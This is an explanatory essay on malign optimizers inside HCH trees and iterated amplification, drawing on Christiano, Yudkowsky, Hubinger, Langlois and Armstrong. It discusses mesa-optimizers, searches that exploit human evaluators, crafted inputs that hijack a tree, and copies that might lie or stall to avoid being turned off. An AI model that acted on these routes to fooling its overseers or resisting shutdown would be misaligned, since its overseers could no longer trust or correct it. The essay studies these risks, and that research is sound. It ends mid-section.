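# Malign subcomputations and emergent optimizers inside large HCH trees

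## What is an HCH tree, and what would count as a malign optimizer inside it?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary machine that answers questions by combining the work of many copies of one person. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that first appeared in January 2016, offered it as the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment". Nobody could build one, but Christiano and others have proposed training AI systems to give the answers it would give, in the hope that a machine made only of a careful, well-meaning person's thinking would stay well-meaning at any size. Critics, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky, answered that a large enough crowd of copies might run a computation with an aim of its own, one that no human in the crowd chose or would recognise.

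### From a definition to a tree

Christiano calls the person Hugh. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh asks it a sub-question, he gets the answer of a second Hugh, who may have asked a third Hugh sub-questions of his own, and so on. This forms a tree with the original question at the root, where each node is one copy of Hugh working on one question. The tree's size depends on the time t that each node may think, the number b of sub-questions it may ask, and the depth d, which is the number of levels below the root. Time spent waiting for replies doesn't count toward t, as the commenter Rafael Harth points out under Christiano's post, so the answers seem immediate to each Hugh.

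Another commenter there, Vaniver, gives a small example. Hugh receives a mathematical conjecture. He can't prove it, but he sees that it would follow from three lemmas, A, B and C, so he sends each to a copy of himself. The copy with lemma A can't prove it either, and splits it into Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy with Aa sees a proof immediately and sends it back. The copy with A gets back some mix of proofs, disproofs and reports of failure, and either writes a verdict on A or asks for more. If each of the three lemmas is split into three and the splitting stops there, the tree uses 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 Hughs. Messages travel only between a node and the node that asked it, so separate branches can't share their work. Vaniver notes that a big tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

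In general, a tree in which every node above the bottom level asks b questions has

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

nodes. For b = 10 and ten levels below the root, that is 11,111,111,111, or about 11 billion. Give each node one day and the tree contains some 30 million years of work. Nine-tenths of the nodes sit on the bottom level and have nobody to ask. The Hugh at the root reads ten answers.

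The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano how much a slightly smaller tree could work out, with ten queries and one day per person and ten levels in all (1.1 billion nodes if the root counts as a level). Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the nodes can pass around pointers to stored data, but he added that this is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it was doubtful because one day is too short even to get fluent in calculus. Nobody has tested the guess. It is more certain that each Hugh in the full tree sees only his own question and at most ten of the 11 billion replies.

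### Why the questions have to run out

If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an endless chain of Hughs, none of whom does any work. Vaniver's policy avoids this because Hugh answers what he can and otherwise asks only about parts of the question. Richard Kennaway, in the same thread, stated more exactly that each sub-question must be smaller than the question it came from, in some ordering that cannot go down forever. He also wondered what anyone gains, since the tree seems to give only the answer Hugh would have reached alone, but faster. With 30 million years of work to do, however, Hugh would never reach that answer alone.

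A cruder way to guarantee that the recursion ends is to limit the number of calls. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit Ought, gives each node a budget. A node that asks a sub-question decides how much of its budget the copy can use, and gets back whatever the copy doesn't use. HCH in the original sense is the limit in which the total number of calls is unbounded.

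Without some such rule, the definition may not pick out a single machine. Let M be the machine and H be Hugh's way of answering when he has a machine. The definition requires M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q, and this equation may have one solution, several or none. If Hugh answers some yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the equation. cousin_it gives a worse example, a "universal answer" worded so that it brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every Hugh consults the machine before he replies, a machine that returns this text to every question fits the definition. Christiano agreed that there is a whole class of solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and that if one of them is bad, someone has to rule it out.

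A depth limit removes the ambiguity. The Hughs on the bottom level have no machine, so their answers depend only on them. Those answers determine the answers one level up, and so on up to the root. Infectious text could still appear, but some Hugh, perhaps near the bottom, would have to write it. In the endless tree, each level could get the text from the level below, so it could exist without any Hugh having originated it.

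### Strong HCH

In the plain version of HCH described so far, each copy of Hugh answers once and is gone. Christiano later described a less restricted variant, strong HCH. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains that the copies in strong HCH can also talk to each other directly and can read and write a shared memory. By then Christiano meant the strong version whenever he wrote "HCH", while most other people still meant the plain one, which is partly why the old discussions are confusing.

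In Ought's account, a pointer is a label that stands for some data, and a node can pass it along without opening it. Hugh couldn't read a list of a million entries in his fifteen minutes (Ought's figure for t), but he can hold a pointer to the list and have copies open it a piece at a time. Pointers can also refer to an earlier conversation, so a node can ask a copy a follow-up question.

Zhu observes that strong HCH can run any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so escapes any limits imposed by the tree shape. Ought reaches the same result using only recursion and pointers, because each Hugh can carry out a single step of a universal Turing machine, looking at one square of its tape, and leave the next step to another copy. A Hugh needs to know only the rule for his step, and he couldn't tell from one square of tape what the program is for.

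### Training a network to stand in for the tree

Eleven billion copies of one man are not available, so the practical proposal is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out and tried. It starts with a model X whose answers are random. A human H takes a question, puts a few sub-questions to X, reads the replies and writes an answer. H and the copies of X together form a system called Amplify^H(X). At first the replies are useless and H answers what he can alone. Training then adjusts X to predict the answers that the whole system gives. Now X can handle the easy questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, X learns those, and the loop goes round again. (To save labour, a second model learns to imitate H's part.)

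Each round adds a level to the tree that X is imitating. A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) calculates that if X starts out useless and H always has two copies of it, then after n rounds X is imitating a group of 2^n − 1 humans. With ten copies, it takes eleven rounds to reach the 11 billion humans in the tree above.

The 2018 experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point graph. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program replaced the human, so the experiments tested the training loop and not whether people can divide up real questions. Even when the loop works, X approximates the tree's answers, not its method. The division into sub-questions is used only to produce training data, and Christiano and colleagues expect that the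 procedure X learns will generally not mirror it.

### Optimizers, and malign ones

The worry is that a subcomputation, meaning any process that part of a tree carries out, could have aims of its own. Examples of subcomputations include one Hugh's day of work, the whole branch under lemma A, and a program whose steps are spread across a million nodes, none of which sees the whole program.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of "optimizer". A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer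 in this example is the person who designed the cap.

The term "malign" comes from a neighbouring debate about the universal prior, a scheme for making predictions that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) that many of those programs would contain agents with preferences of their own, and that these agents would try to steer the predictions. By analogy, a subcomputation in an HCH tree is malign if it selects its outputs to advance an aim that the humans in the tree do not share. Nobody needs to have written that aim into the program. In Xu's argument, the agents work out for themselves that they should predict well first and exert influence later, so searching the code for a malign instruction would find nothing.

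Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, gives a more everyday example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Someone asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and gets one that solves every cube but also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. It is easy to check that a program does what someone asked for, but much harder to check that nothing also optimized it for something else.

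Chess is a good test of these definitions. Zhu remarks that HCH could play Go by sheer tree search, and the same method works for chess. The root Hugh gets a position, lists thirty legal moves and hands each resulting position to a copy, who does the same for the opponent's replies. Four moves down, the bottom-level Hughs add up the pieces on each side and report a number, and every Hugh above them passes up whichever number is best for the player to move. Together, about 838,000 Hughs carry out a chess engine's search by hand. The tree is an optimizer because it searches over moves and ranks them by a score, even though most of the Hughs only count pieces. It is harmless because the humans want a good move, the piece count is a fair stand-in for that, and nothing off the board affects the choice.

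If a mistake in the instructions makes the root Hugh pick the move with the worst number, the engine optimizes for losing, an aim that no Hugh has. It then meets the definition of malign, but the word seems too strong for a program that is bad at chess. The definition probably needs to account for the scale of the possible harm. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. An engine that throws games is a nuisance, but one that picked its moves for their effect on the person reading them would be more worrying.

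### One wrong answer, four histories

Suppose someone asks whether a cipher is secure and is wrongly told "yes", and people rely on that answer. The error could have several causes.

The least interesting kind of failure is an honest mistake, such as a Hugh overlooking a case in one of the lemmas. These mistakes aren't biased toward any particular outcome, and a second copy of Hugh who checks the same lemma has a fair chance of catching them.

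A Hugh might also hit by chance on an argument that is false but extraordinarily convincing, and every node up to the root might believe it. Zhu describes an extreme version, in which an AI assistant accidentally talks its user into terrorism while thinking only in ways that the user approves of. The answer does harm, possibly a great deal, but no process picked the argument because it would mislead, so there is no optimizer to find. Rechecking helps less here than in the overlooked case, because every checker is the same man and is likely to fall for the same argument. Zhu calls the problem potentially severe but not a dealbreaker, partly because a very able human assistant could mislead someone in the same way, and partly because a more rational person can drift into fewer such conclusions. The second reason is reassuring only if Hugh is very rational. If the tree instead produced a thousand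 arguments and passed up the most persuasive one, the error would no longer be an accident.

In the third history, one branch looking for attacks on the cipher found and ran a program that seemed good at the job. The program contained a model of whoever would read its output, and it returned the lemma most likely to get a breakable cipher into use. This is a malign optimizer run by the tree. Unlike the accident, it would have responded to a different check by the humans by searching for a lemma that passed that check.

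In the last history, the tree would have said "no", but the answer came from a network that had learned to imitate the tree and had an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training, the base optimizer, searches for network weights that do well on the training examples, and it may find a network that itself runs a search, guided by an objective that nobody specified. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and the difference shows only when the doors are blue. The mesa-optimizer here is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. Older texts speak of "optimization daemons", a term that Hubinger and colleagues wanted to retire because it made people think of something human. "Mesa-optimizer" can also cover a program that a tree's own search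 finds, since a tree that searches is an optimization process too.

Perfect training would remove a fault in the model but not a fault in the tree. The network would give exactly the tree's answer to every question, so the mesa-optimizer's wrong answer would disappear, but the network would still reproduce the malign program's answer. Cotra accordingly lists two conditions for iterated amplification to be safe. Neither the training step nor the step in which a human and many copies of the model work together may introduce misaligned optimization. Better training methods can help only with the training step. Christiano acknowledged the risk in the other step, writing in his exchange with Yudkowsky that "even if the agents are aligned, they can implement unaligned optimization", and that the whole approach depends on making the group more capable without such optimization.

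## How could a tree of well-meaning humans pursue an aim that none of them has?

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a group of aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization. They disagree about whether a very large tree would do so by default or only if something specific pushed it that way.

Yudkowsky argues in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that the nodes' good intentions need not govern what a large tree does, because an agent's good intentions govern only what the agent understands, and the tree may come to understand things that no single node does.

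Yudkowsky illustrates this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters to produce sensible replies in Chinese. Searle took the man's ignorance as proof that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even if the man can't, but then the man has no say in the conversation. If the replies include a dinner order, his taste in food doesn't affect it. Letting him break the rules whenever his conscience objects wouldn't help, because he can't tell an order for noodles from an order for poison.

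A careful Hugh might refuse to pass on anything he doesn't understand. His good intentions would then have a little influence even over things beyond his understanding, but the tree could no longer give any answer that depends on passing those things on.

The second premise is true of some trees and false of others. When Vaniver's tree proves a conjecture from its lemmas, nobody has the whole proof in his head, but each step is understood by some Hugh, and the Hugh above him knows what the step is for. In Ought's tree that runs a Turing machine, nobody knows what the steps accomplish together. Hugh fills every position in both trees, so his character can't explain the difference.

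Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano on what a large tree would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other such people, none of whom have any idea of the global picture. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

### Algebra by the end of the day

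Yudkowsky's test case is a tree of workers who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are bright enough to get to algebra by the evening. He asks how such a tree could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. It can go faster if it accounts for how the slope of the error changes as the weights change, but the table of that information, the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network of a million weights. Hessian-free optimization gets much of the benefit without writing the table out, by calculating only the table's effect on one chosen direction at a time.

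Yudkowsky picked Hessian-free optimization because it has no obvious everyday comparison. Someone who doesn't know calculus can get a feel for second derivatives by thinking about acceleration. But no such comparison would let them use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design, and even if one did, they would be very unlikely to come up with it. So no worker ever understands the invention. If the tree produces it anyway, Yudkowsky thinks the workers must in effect be running an artificial general intelligence by hand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The workers couldn't tell whether the tree was using the method for good or evil.

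A commenter under the post calls such workers "human transistors". A transistor switches the same way whether the computer is running a payroll or a virus. The commenter gives the example of working out how to upload a human mind and run it at 10,000 times normal speed, which would take a competent scientist at least a year of reasoning, with each conclusion building on earlier ones. In a tree of short-lived workers, that reasoning would have to happen inside a program that they run together. The workers don't know how to make such a program safe, so they either refuse to run it and leave the problem unsolved, or run it and take the risk.

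Much depends on how long each worker has. The same commenter finds it plausible that large teams of scientists who think for a week each could safely match any human intellectual progress, but doubts that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. Those ten million have about 190 years of working time between them. A newcomer with a week might spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still have time to add to it. Nobody can catch up in ten minutes, so no one has enough of the problem in his head to see where the work is going.

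Yudkowsky's view is similar. He believes that a civilization of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things". But iterated amplification needs many examples of human work to train on, and as Yudkowsky understood the plan, nobody could collect enough of them if each took a month. So the Hugh that a network learns to imitate probably gets a day or less, even though an idealized Hugh can have as long as he likes.

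Christiano responded by proposing to run the experiment. He ruled out Hessian-free optimization as the task, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, but he thought other tasks were within reach, including some that looked even harder to him. One commenter thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to split such tasks "fairly", meaning without acting as transistors, and expected good demonstrations within one or two years. When somebody asked about the demonstrations two years later, the reply was that work on easier problems, in physics, was making reasonable progress but much more slowly than hoped. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that people take naturally to this way of working. Defenders of the approach argue that many nodes can share formal knowledge that none of them could absorb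 alone.

### A program that nobody decided to run

Yudkowsky's workers run a program because the task requires one, but a tree could also run one without anyone in it deciding to. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and he listed malign optimization that the approach itself would amplify as a possible dealbreaker. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for a comment about trees in which each node sees only a small piece of the input. The small pieces are meant to protect the humans, since a short message has less room for something that could corrupt its reader. Langlois argues that such nodes can still carry out any computation together, so the right input might make them carry out one that an attacker has chosen.

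He compares this to return-oriented programming, a form of hacking in which the attacker makes a computer run pieces of a program's existing code in a new order, without adding any code. Each piece still does what its author intended. Each Hugh could likewise follow reasonable instructions without a mistake while the tree ran the attacker's program. The ability to run any program is also common and not easy for designers to leave out. For example, a processor can do it using only "mov", an instruction that copies data from one place to another.

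Langlois also includes William Saunders's point that the less each Hugh sees, the harder it may be for the tree to recognise a malicious input. Protecting each node may therefore make the whole tree more vulnerable. Langlois's argument establishes that a tree could be open to this kind of attack, but gives little indication of how easily anyone could find an input that works. Still, it weakens the idea that the humans need only resolve not to run strange programs.

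### Where would the aim come from?

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano replies that misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" and results from specific optimization pressures in a system. He never claimed that good parts make a good whole. He wants to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them in a way that makes the group more capable without adding such optimization, and repeat the process.

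Yudkowsky is right that the taste of the man in the Chinese Room has no effect on the dinner order. The order instead reflects whatever went into the rule book. If a kind person who knew Chinese wrote the rules, the man's ignorance does no harm. If somebody tried out billions of rule books and kept the one whose replies got the best reactions, there is much more reason to worry. Yudkowsky's argument removes a reason to trust the tree, but Christiano replies that we would also need a reason to distrust it.

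That reply leaves him with a lot to do, because he has to find and deal with every source of pressure. He accepts that if he misses one, "we're back to square one". He thinks the disagreement comes from different views of how far people can break intellectual work into parts, and hopes that simple tests will resolve it.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah summarised Christiano's position in a newsletter as being that there is "no optimization pressure to be unaligned". A commenter replied that of course there is, that even ordinary people who get others to act for them face it in what economists call principal-agent problems, and that saying one has removed it is "willful blindness". Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and that he had never claimed to have done it, which his original wording supports. He also objected to the word "even", because human employees bring their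 whole evolutionary history and their own thinking to the job, so hiring one involves a huge amount of pressure. Hugh has the same evolutionary history, however, so the tree's advantage is that he is working for another Hugh.

Christiano then listed three pressures he did take seriously: optimization the humans run on purpose, selection among the ideas that pass through them, and the occasional human who reasons malignly.

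### Optimization that the humans run on purpose

Some of it may be hard to avoid. A tree whose members refuse to use any powerful optimization might be safe, but people would have little use for its answers if less careful AI systems gave better ones. The tree itself can be very inefficient, since a trained network eventually does its work, but the resulting system has to compete. Christiano thinks even a tenfold slowdown would leave it "almost totally doomed". The Hughs may therefore knowingly set up an optimization process and find that they can't align it.

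Yudkowsky's example is a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidates, keeps the ones that score best and recombines them to make the next batch. Suppose the score is the approval of the humans in the tree, who have an IQ of 90 and live for one day. If the algorithm produces something much smarter than them, Yudkowsky expects it to get its high scores by hacking these humans, who "are not secure systems". None of them wants that, since they asked only for candidates they'd approve of. Deliberate search is probably the most direct way for a tree to acquire an aim of its own, because the humans themselves do the selecting.

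### Ideas that survive the journey up

The second kind of pressure, which Christiano calls "memetic" selection, arises without anyone setting it up. The name comes from "meme", the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for an idea or habit that spreads between people somewhat as a gene spreads through a population. If people pass on some ideas more readily than others, those ideas will become more common, whether or not they are true. Full evolution of this kind needs copying, variation and unequal spread. It isn't obvious that a plain HCH tree has all three, since each Hugh forgets everything at the end of his day.

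His answer remains after he is gone, though, and the Hugh above can put parts of it into his own answer. On the way up, each answer has only one reader, so an idea from the bottom of the ten-level tree can reach the root in ten handovers but can't multiply. It can multiply on the way down, because a Hugh who finds a reply striking can quote it in the background notes to his later questions, and the copies who read those notes can quote it in their own.

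How far an idea can spread therefore depends on the order of work. If every Hugh sends off his ten questions at once, no reply can affect another question, and an idea from the bottom can only move up the tree. If he asks them one at a time and lets each reply shape the next question, a single idea could in principle pass through all 11 billion Hughs. In strong HCH, which has a shared memory, one Hugh can put an idea where everybody will read it.

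Variation is easy to come by. The Hughs are identical but their questions are not, and each of them rewrites what he passes on.

To illustrate unequal spread, suppose a dull remark has a 50% chance of getting past each Hugh on its way up, and a gripping one has a 95% chance. The dull remark gets through ten levels about one time in a thousand (0.5^10), and the gripping one about six times in ten (0.95^10). The filter is more consistent because the same man is at every level, so wording that works on one Hugh will tend to work on the next. Over a hundred levels even the gripping remark usually fails. A remark needs about a 99.3% chance at each level to have even odds of reaching the root.

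This is fine as long as messages get past Hugh because they are true. A sound proof should get through more often than a faulty one, and the tree depends on that. But urgency or flattery might also help a message through, and when a question has no outside test, the tree has only the opinions of other Hughs to correct for them. Yudkowsky draws a related contrast with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Christiano offered as a model for his scheme. AlphaGo's training has a definite standard, because the rules of Go determine who wins. A network that trained only on its own longer deliberations would have no such standard, and could settle on bad moves with nothing to show that they were bad.

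Christiano suggests this might be dangerous because selection among the ideas of 10^100 humans should be much stronger than the selection that produced human beings. If each node asks ten questions, a tree reaches that size at a hundred levels below the root, which corresponds to 101 rounds of iterated amplification. It would contain more people than the observable universe has atoms. Evolution had far fewer organisms and no foresight, yet it produced creatures that make plans. In an interview that a commenter quotes under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky observes that natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but humans ended up with hundreds of little goals, none of which is explicitly to spread genes.

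The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because 10^100 is the number of people in the tree, not the number of generations. Evolution built brains over a very long series of generations, each starting from the survivors of the last. In a hundred-level tree where every Hugh asks all his questions at once, an idea from the bottom is handed over a hundred times. Picking one message out of 10^100 supplies about 332 bits of information, roughly as much as 42 characters of ordinary computer text. That is a severe filter, but on its own it couldn't assemble a complicated mechanism from scratch. But the tree has less to assemble, because it starts with the writings of an intelligent man, while evolution started with random mutations. The limit on generations also disappears if the Hughs ask their questions one at a time or have a shared memory.

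Like the bottle cap, even a supremely persuasive message was shaped by a selection process but doesn't search for anything, so it is not yet an optimizer. It could become one if it contained a procedure that the Hughs carried out. For example, a reply might end with sensible-sounding advice to draft several versions of any important finding, test them on a few copies of Hugh, and send up the version that convinces the most of them, with this advice included. Hughs who follow the advice are searching for the most persuasive version, and that objective is now written into their instructions, though each may think he is just trying to be clear. Answers written this way would move up the tree more often than others, and the advice would go with them.

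Nobody knows how likely this is. Writing about training AI systems, Christiano responded to the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution did not try to prevent such an outcome, while people can look for trouble and adjust. The Hughs could do this too, by learning to distrust advice about persuading other Hughs or by having the tree screen its own transcripts. But they would first have to recognise the advice as dangerous, and the version most likely to reach them is one that other Hughs failed to recognise.

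### One Hugh in a billion

Christiano calls his remaining source of pressure "malign consequentialism". In this case, a normally well-intentioned person does have a harmful aim, if only for a day, and chooses what to say in order to achieve it. He thinks this might arise at random or in particular situations.

The risk seems manageable if Hughs turn malign at random. If one Hugh in a billion does, the tree of 11 billion has about eleven malign Hughs. Most likely ten are on the bottom level, where each writes one reply to one reader, who has nine more Hughs above him. The chance that the root Hugh is malign is still one in a billion. A malign Hugh near the bottom can do serious harm only with a message that the others will pass on, but he would try to write such a message, and selection among ideas would then spread it without his help.

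Some situations are worse because the copies share their weaknesses. If a certain kind of question leads Hugh to decide that the person at the top can't be trusted with the truth, every copy who gets such a question will probably decide the same. A copy asked for a second opinion would then lie too.

The motive could be ordinary self-interest. One commenter notes that a node high in the tree has great power through all the assistants below it, and that even a slight desire for personal happiness might tempt nodes to trade favours until the whole bureaucracy became corrupt. Another wonders whether copies who realised that someone would turn them off when the job was done might work slowly to live longer. Nodes have few chances to bargain in plain HCH, where separate branches can't communicate, but many in strong HCH.

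### The company as a test case

Large companies are the closest observed thing to a tree of humans. Most of their employees mean no harm, and together they make things that none of them could make alone. In notes under Yudkowsky's post, a reader called Eli says that ordinary bureaucracies do behave in unaligned ways, but only moderately. He thinks this is because executives have a fairly good idea of the whole picture. They rely on middle managers for the details, but a small team usually has too little power to do much damage unnoticed. Eli accepts that people could arrange small agents into a superintelligence that none of them understands, but he doubts that every arrangement would be like that, especially a hierarchy whose top levels have a high-level view of the plan.

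The tree should have less harmful competition than a company. Employees compete for money and promotion, which causes much of what goes wrong in companies. Copies of Hugh have much less to compete for, because they will be gone by evening.

But a company can also go wrong without selfish staff. Suppose a bank promotes whichever branch managers open the most accounts. After ten years, its senior managers will mostly be people whose methods open a lot of accounts, including some that customers didn't need. This can happen even if none of the managers meant to mislead anyone. The bank now behaves as though it had an aim that its staff might disown. Replacing every manager with a copy of one decent person wouldn't entirely fix this if the bank kept copying the methods of its most successful branches.

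Companies also have protections that the tree lacks. Employees who stay for years learn what the firm is for, and can ask in person why an instruction looks odd. Customers complain when the product doesn't work. The biggest employers have a few million staff, thousands of times fewer than the 11 billion Hughs. Their specialists have spent years learning the parts of the work that their managers don't understand, while Yudkowsky's tree has no specialists, only people who learned algebra that afternoon. Unlike Eli's executives, the root Hugh may have nobody who understands the details well enough to handle them for him.

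## What goes wrong when the tree searches a huge space of possible answers?

The Hughs will sometimes have good reason to run a search, which can bring strong optimization into the tree. A mathematician who is stuck may suddenly see the key idea and be unable to say where it came from. He can't break that insight into sub-questions, so a tree that only divides questions might never reach it. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano suggests that the tree could get the same result by brute force, generating a huge number of candidate ideas, having other parts of the tree judge them, and returning the best. He adds that this introduces a powerful optimization, which may find an attack on the judging process.

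### How much the tree can search

The Hughs can divide up the candidates without anyone writing out a list. The root Hugh gives each of his ten copies a different digit, each copy adds a second digit for each of his own ten copies, and so on down. After ten levels, every Hugh at the bottom has a different ten-digit number, which he converts to binary and treats as his candidate. These 10^10 Hughs are enough to cover all 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) strings of 33 bits, with some Hughs left idle. Each has a day to judge his candidate. Each Hugh above them compares the ten reports he gets and passes the best one up.

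Thirty-three bits is about four characters of text, but each extra level multiplies the number of candidates by ten, which adds 3.3 bits. A tree of 10^100 nodes can cover every string of about 332 bits, or 41 characters. Those strings include "The cipher is secure if the key is random" and every other sentence of that length, true or false. Covering every possible page of 2,000 characters would take about 4,800 levels.

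Most strings are gibberish, so Christiano suggests drawing the candidates from ideas that humans would propose. Identical copies with identical instructions would all propose the same thing, so each would need a different starting point, such as a few random words. If a Hugh who starts this way has a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of the key idea in a day, 10^10 of them will find it about ten times, but somebody still has to recognise it.

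### What complexity theory adds

Evan Hubinger proved a more general result about which problems the tree can solve in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). "Weak HCH" is the plain version, without pointers or shared memory. EXP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length n of the question. Trying every string of n bits is one such computation, and for n = 100 there are 2^100, or about 10^30, strings to try.

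In the proof, the Hughs work out what a Turing machine does without any of them seeing its whole tape. To find the machine's state and the symbol under its head after step i, a Hugh asks three copies about step i − 1. One gives him the state and the symbol under the head, and the other two give him the symbols just to the left and right. He then applies the machine's rules to get his answer. A copy who has to find a neighbouring symbol asks where the head moved and looks up the corresponding square one step earlier. The answers for step 0 are part of the set-up. Every question stays short because even a step number as large as 2^100 has only 31 digits.

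The result depends on assumptions from Hubinger's earlier post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. The post assumes that Hugh can reliably solve any problem in P, the class of problems whose solution time grows no faster than a power of the input size, and nothing harder. It also assumes that the training procedure and the model it produces can be arbitrarily strong, and that Hugh can consult the model during training. HCH "accesses" EXP if, for every problem in the class, Hugh has some strategy that makes an optimal model always answer correctly, even if Hugh can't check the answer. The results are lower bounds, so the tree may be able to solve harder problems.

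In practice the tree could not come close to this. Hubinger's strategy needs a level for every step of the machine, and the branches repeat each other's work, so even a thousand-step run would take more than 10^300 Hughs. Exhaustive search takes much less computation because its depth grows only with the length of the candidates. One commenter objects that no physical machine could follow the ideal policy the proof describes, so safety arguments about that policy may not apply to anything people can build. Another replies that real models won't be optimal, but that it is still useful to know what would happen if they were. They also note that humans don't fit the assumption about P very well, since they can solve small logic puzzles from a class thought to be harder than P but can't multiply a trillion numbers.

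The theorem is also about problems with a definite right answer, for which Hugh has a strategy that never errs. For most questions people would want to ask a tree, Hugh has to judge whether an answer is good, and he sometimes gets it wrong.

### How search finds the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose that a fraction g of all candidates is good and accepted by the evaluator, the part of the tree that judges them, and that a fraction e is bad but accepted anyway. The bad share of the accepted candidates is

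e / (e + g).

Suppose that, on a hard problem, a fraction g = 10^-9 of candidate answers are good, and a fraction e = 10^-6 are bad but fool the evaluator. The bad share of accepted answers is then 10^-6 / (10^-6 + 10^-9), or about 99.9%. In a search of 10^10 candidates, the evaluator would accept ten good answers and 10,000 bad ones.

These numbers are made up, but the evaluator in the example is very good. If it were tested on a thousand bad answers, it would have a 99.9% chance of rejecting them all. However, good answers are even rarer than its mistakes.

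The share of accepted answers that are bad doesn't depend on how many candidates the tree tries, but the tree is more likely to accept something in a bigger search. After a thousand candidates, it will almost certainly report, correctly, that it found nothing, whereas after ten billion it will return an answer that is almost certainly wrong.

A second check helps less when it shares the first one's mistakes, and here both evaluators are Hugh. If their mistakes were unrelated, a second evaluator with the same one-in-a-million error rate would cut e to 10^-12, and the bad share would fall to about 0.1% as long as it kept all the good candidates. But if nine out of ten bad candidates that fool Hugh once also fool him again, e falls only to 9 × 10^-7 and the bad share is still 99.9%.

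*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about using AI agents to do alignment research. Under optimization pressure, the agents' mistakes tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same weights and training data may also make more correlated mistakes than different people would, and a tree of identical Hughs is an extreme case of this correlation.

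### Siren worlds

A search can go badly wrong even if no candidate is trying to fool anyone. For example, a false proof may have its gap in a place where Hugh never looks. Some candidates could also be programs with aims of their own, which is a further danger.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), written partly in response to an earlier proposal by Christiano that involved searching through possible futures. He begins with an evil AI that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors. If they approve of one, it becomes real. The AI designs a "siren world", which seems irresistibly attractive but hides terrible suffering in details the inspectors will never reach. This is possible because any set of inspections is far simpler than a whole universe.

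Armstrong then removes the evil AI, which was only there to show that such a world could exist. The siren world is still one of the possible worlds, so an exhaustive search will eventually reach it, and the inspectors will fall for it just as if somebody had designed it.

Siren worlds may be rare, since they must contain the means of hiding the suffering as well as the suffering itself. Armstrong is more worried about "marketing worlds", which hide no particular evil but score extremely well on the inspection. He imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on some test of happiness. One has a population of happy people whom it leaves alone, and the other has puppets whose actions and apparent feelings it controls completely. The puppets will probably win, because happy people would rather do other things than prove to an observer that they are happy. Adding another inspection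 doesn't remove the problem, since the search will then favour worlds that pass that one too.

A commenter asked how anyone could search through universes, and said he didn't see how a siren world could seduce him if he had no way to observe it. That is a fair objection to Armstrong's example, but it has less force against a tree whose candidates are short texts, because a 332-bit search has a Hugh to read every one.

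Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. A thousand random worlds probably won't include a siren or marketing world, but they probably won't include a good one either, and he guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion. He prefers to choose at random among the acceptable worlds, or to take the first acceptable one, as a commenter suggested. The inspectors could also consider only the results of 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million worlds (2^25), provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI that is trying to pass the inspection.

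Choosing at random among the accepted candidates avoids a search for whatever looks best. This works for Armstrong because he expects really acceptable worlds to outnumber the impostors, so g is larger than e. In the cipher-like case above, with g = 10^-9 and e = 10^-6, a random choice is wrong 99.9% of the time. Picking the highest scorer could do better or worse, depending on whether Hugh gives top marks to sound answers or to answers that exploit his weaknesses.

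### When the search itself is malign

If a search returns a false proof because Hugh overlooked a case, that is an honest mistake, and "malign" seems the wrong word for it.

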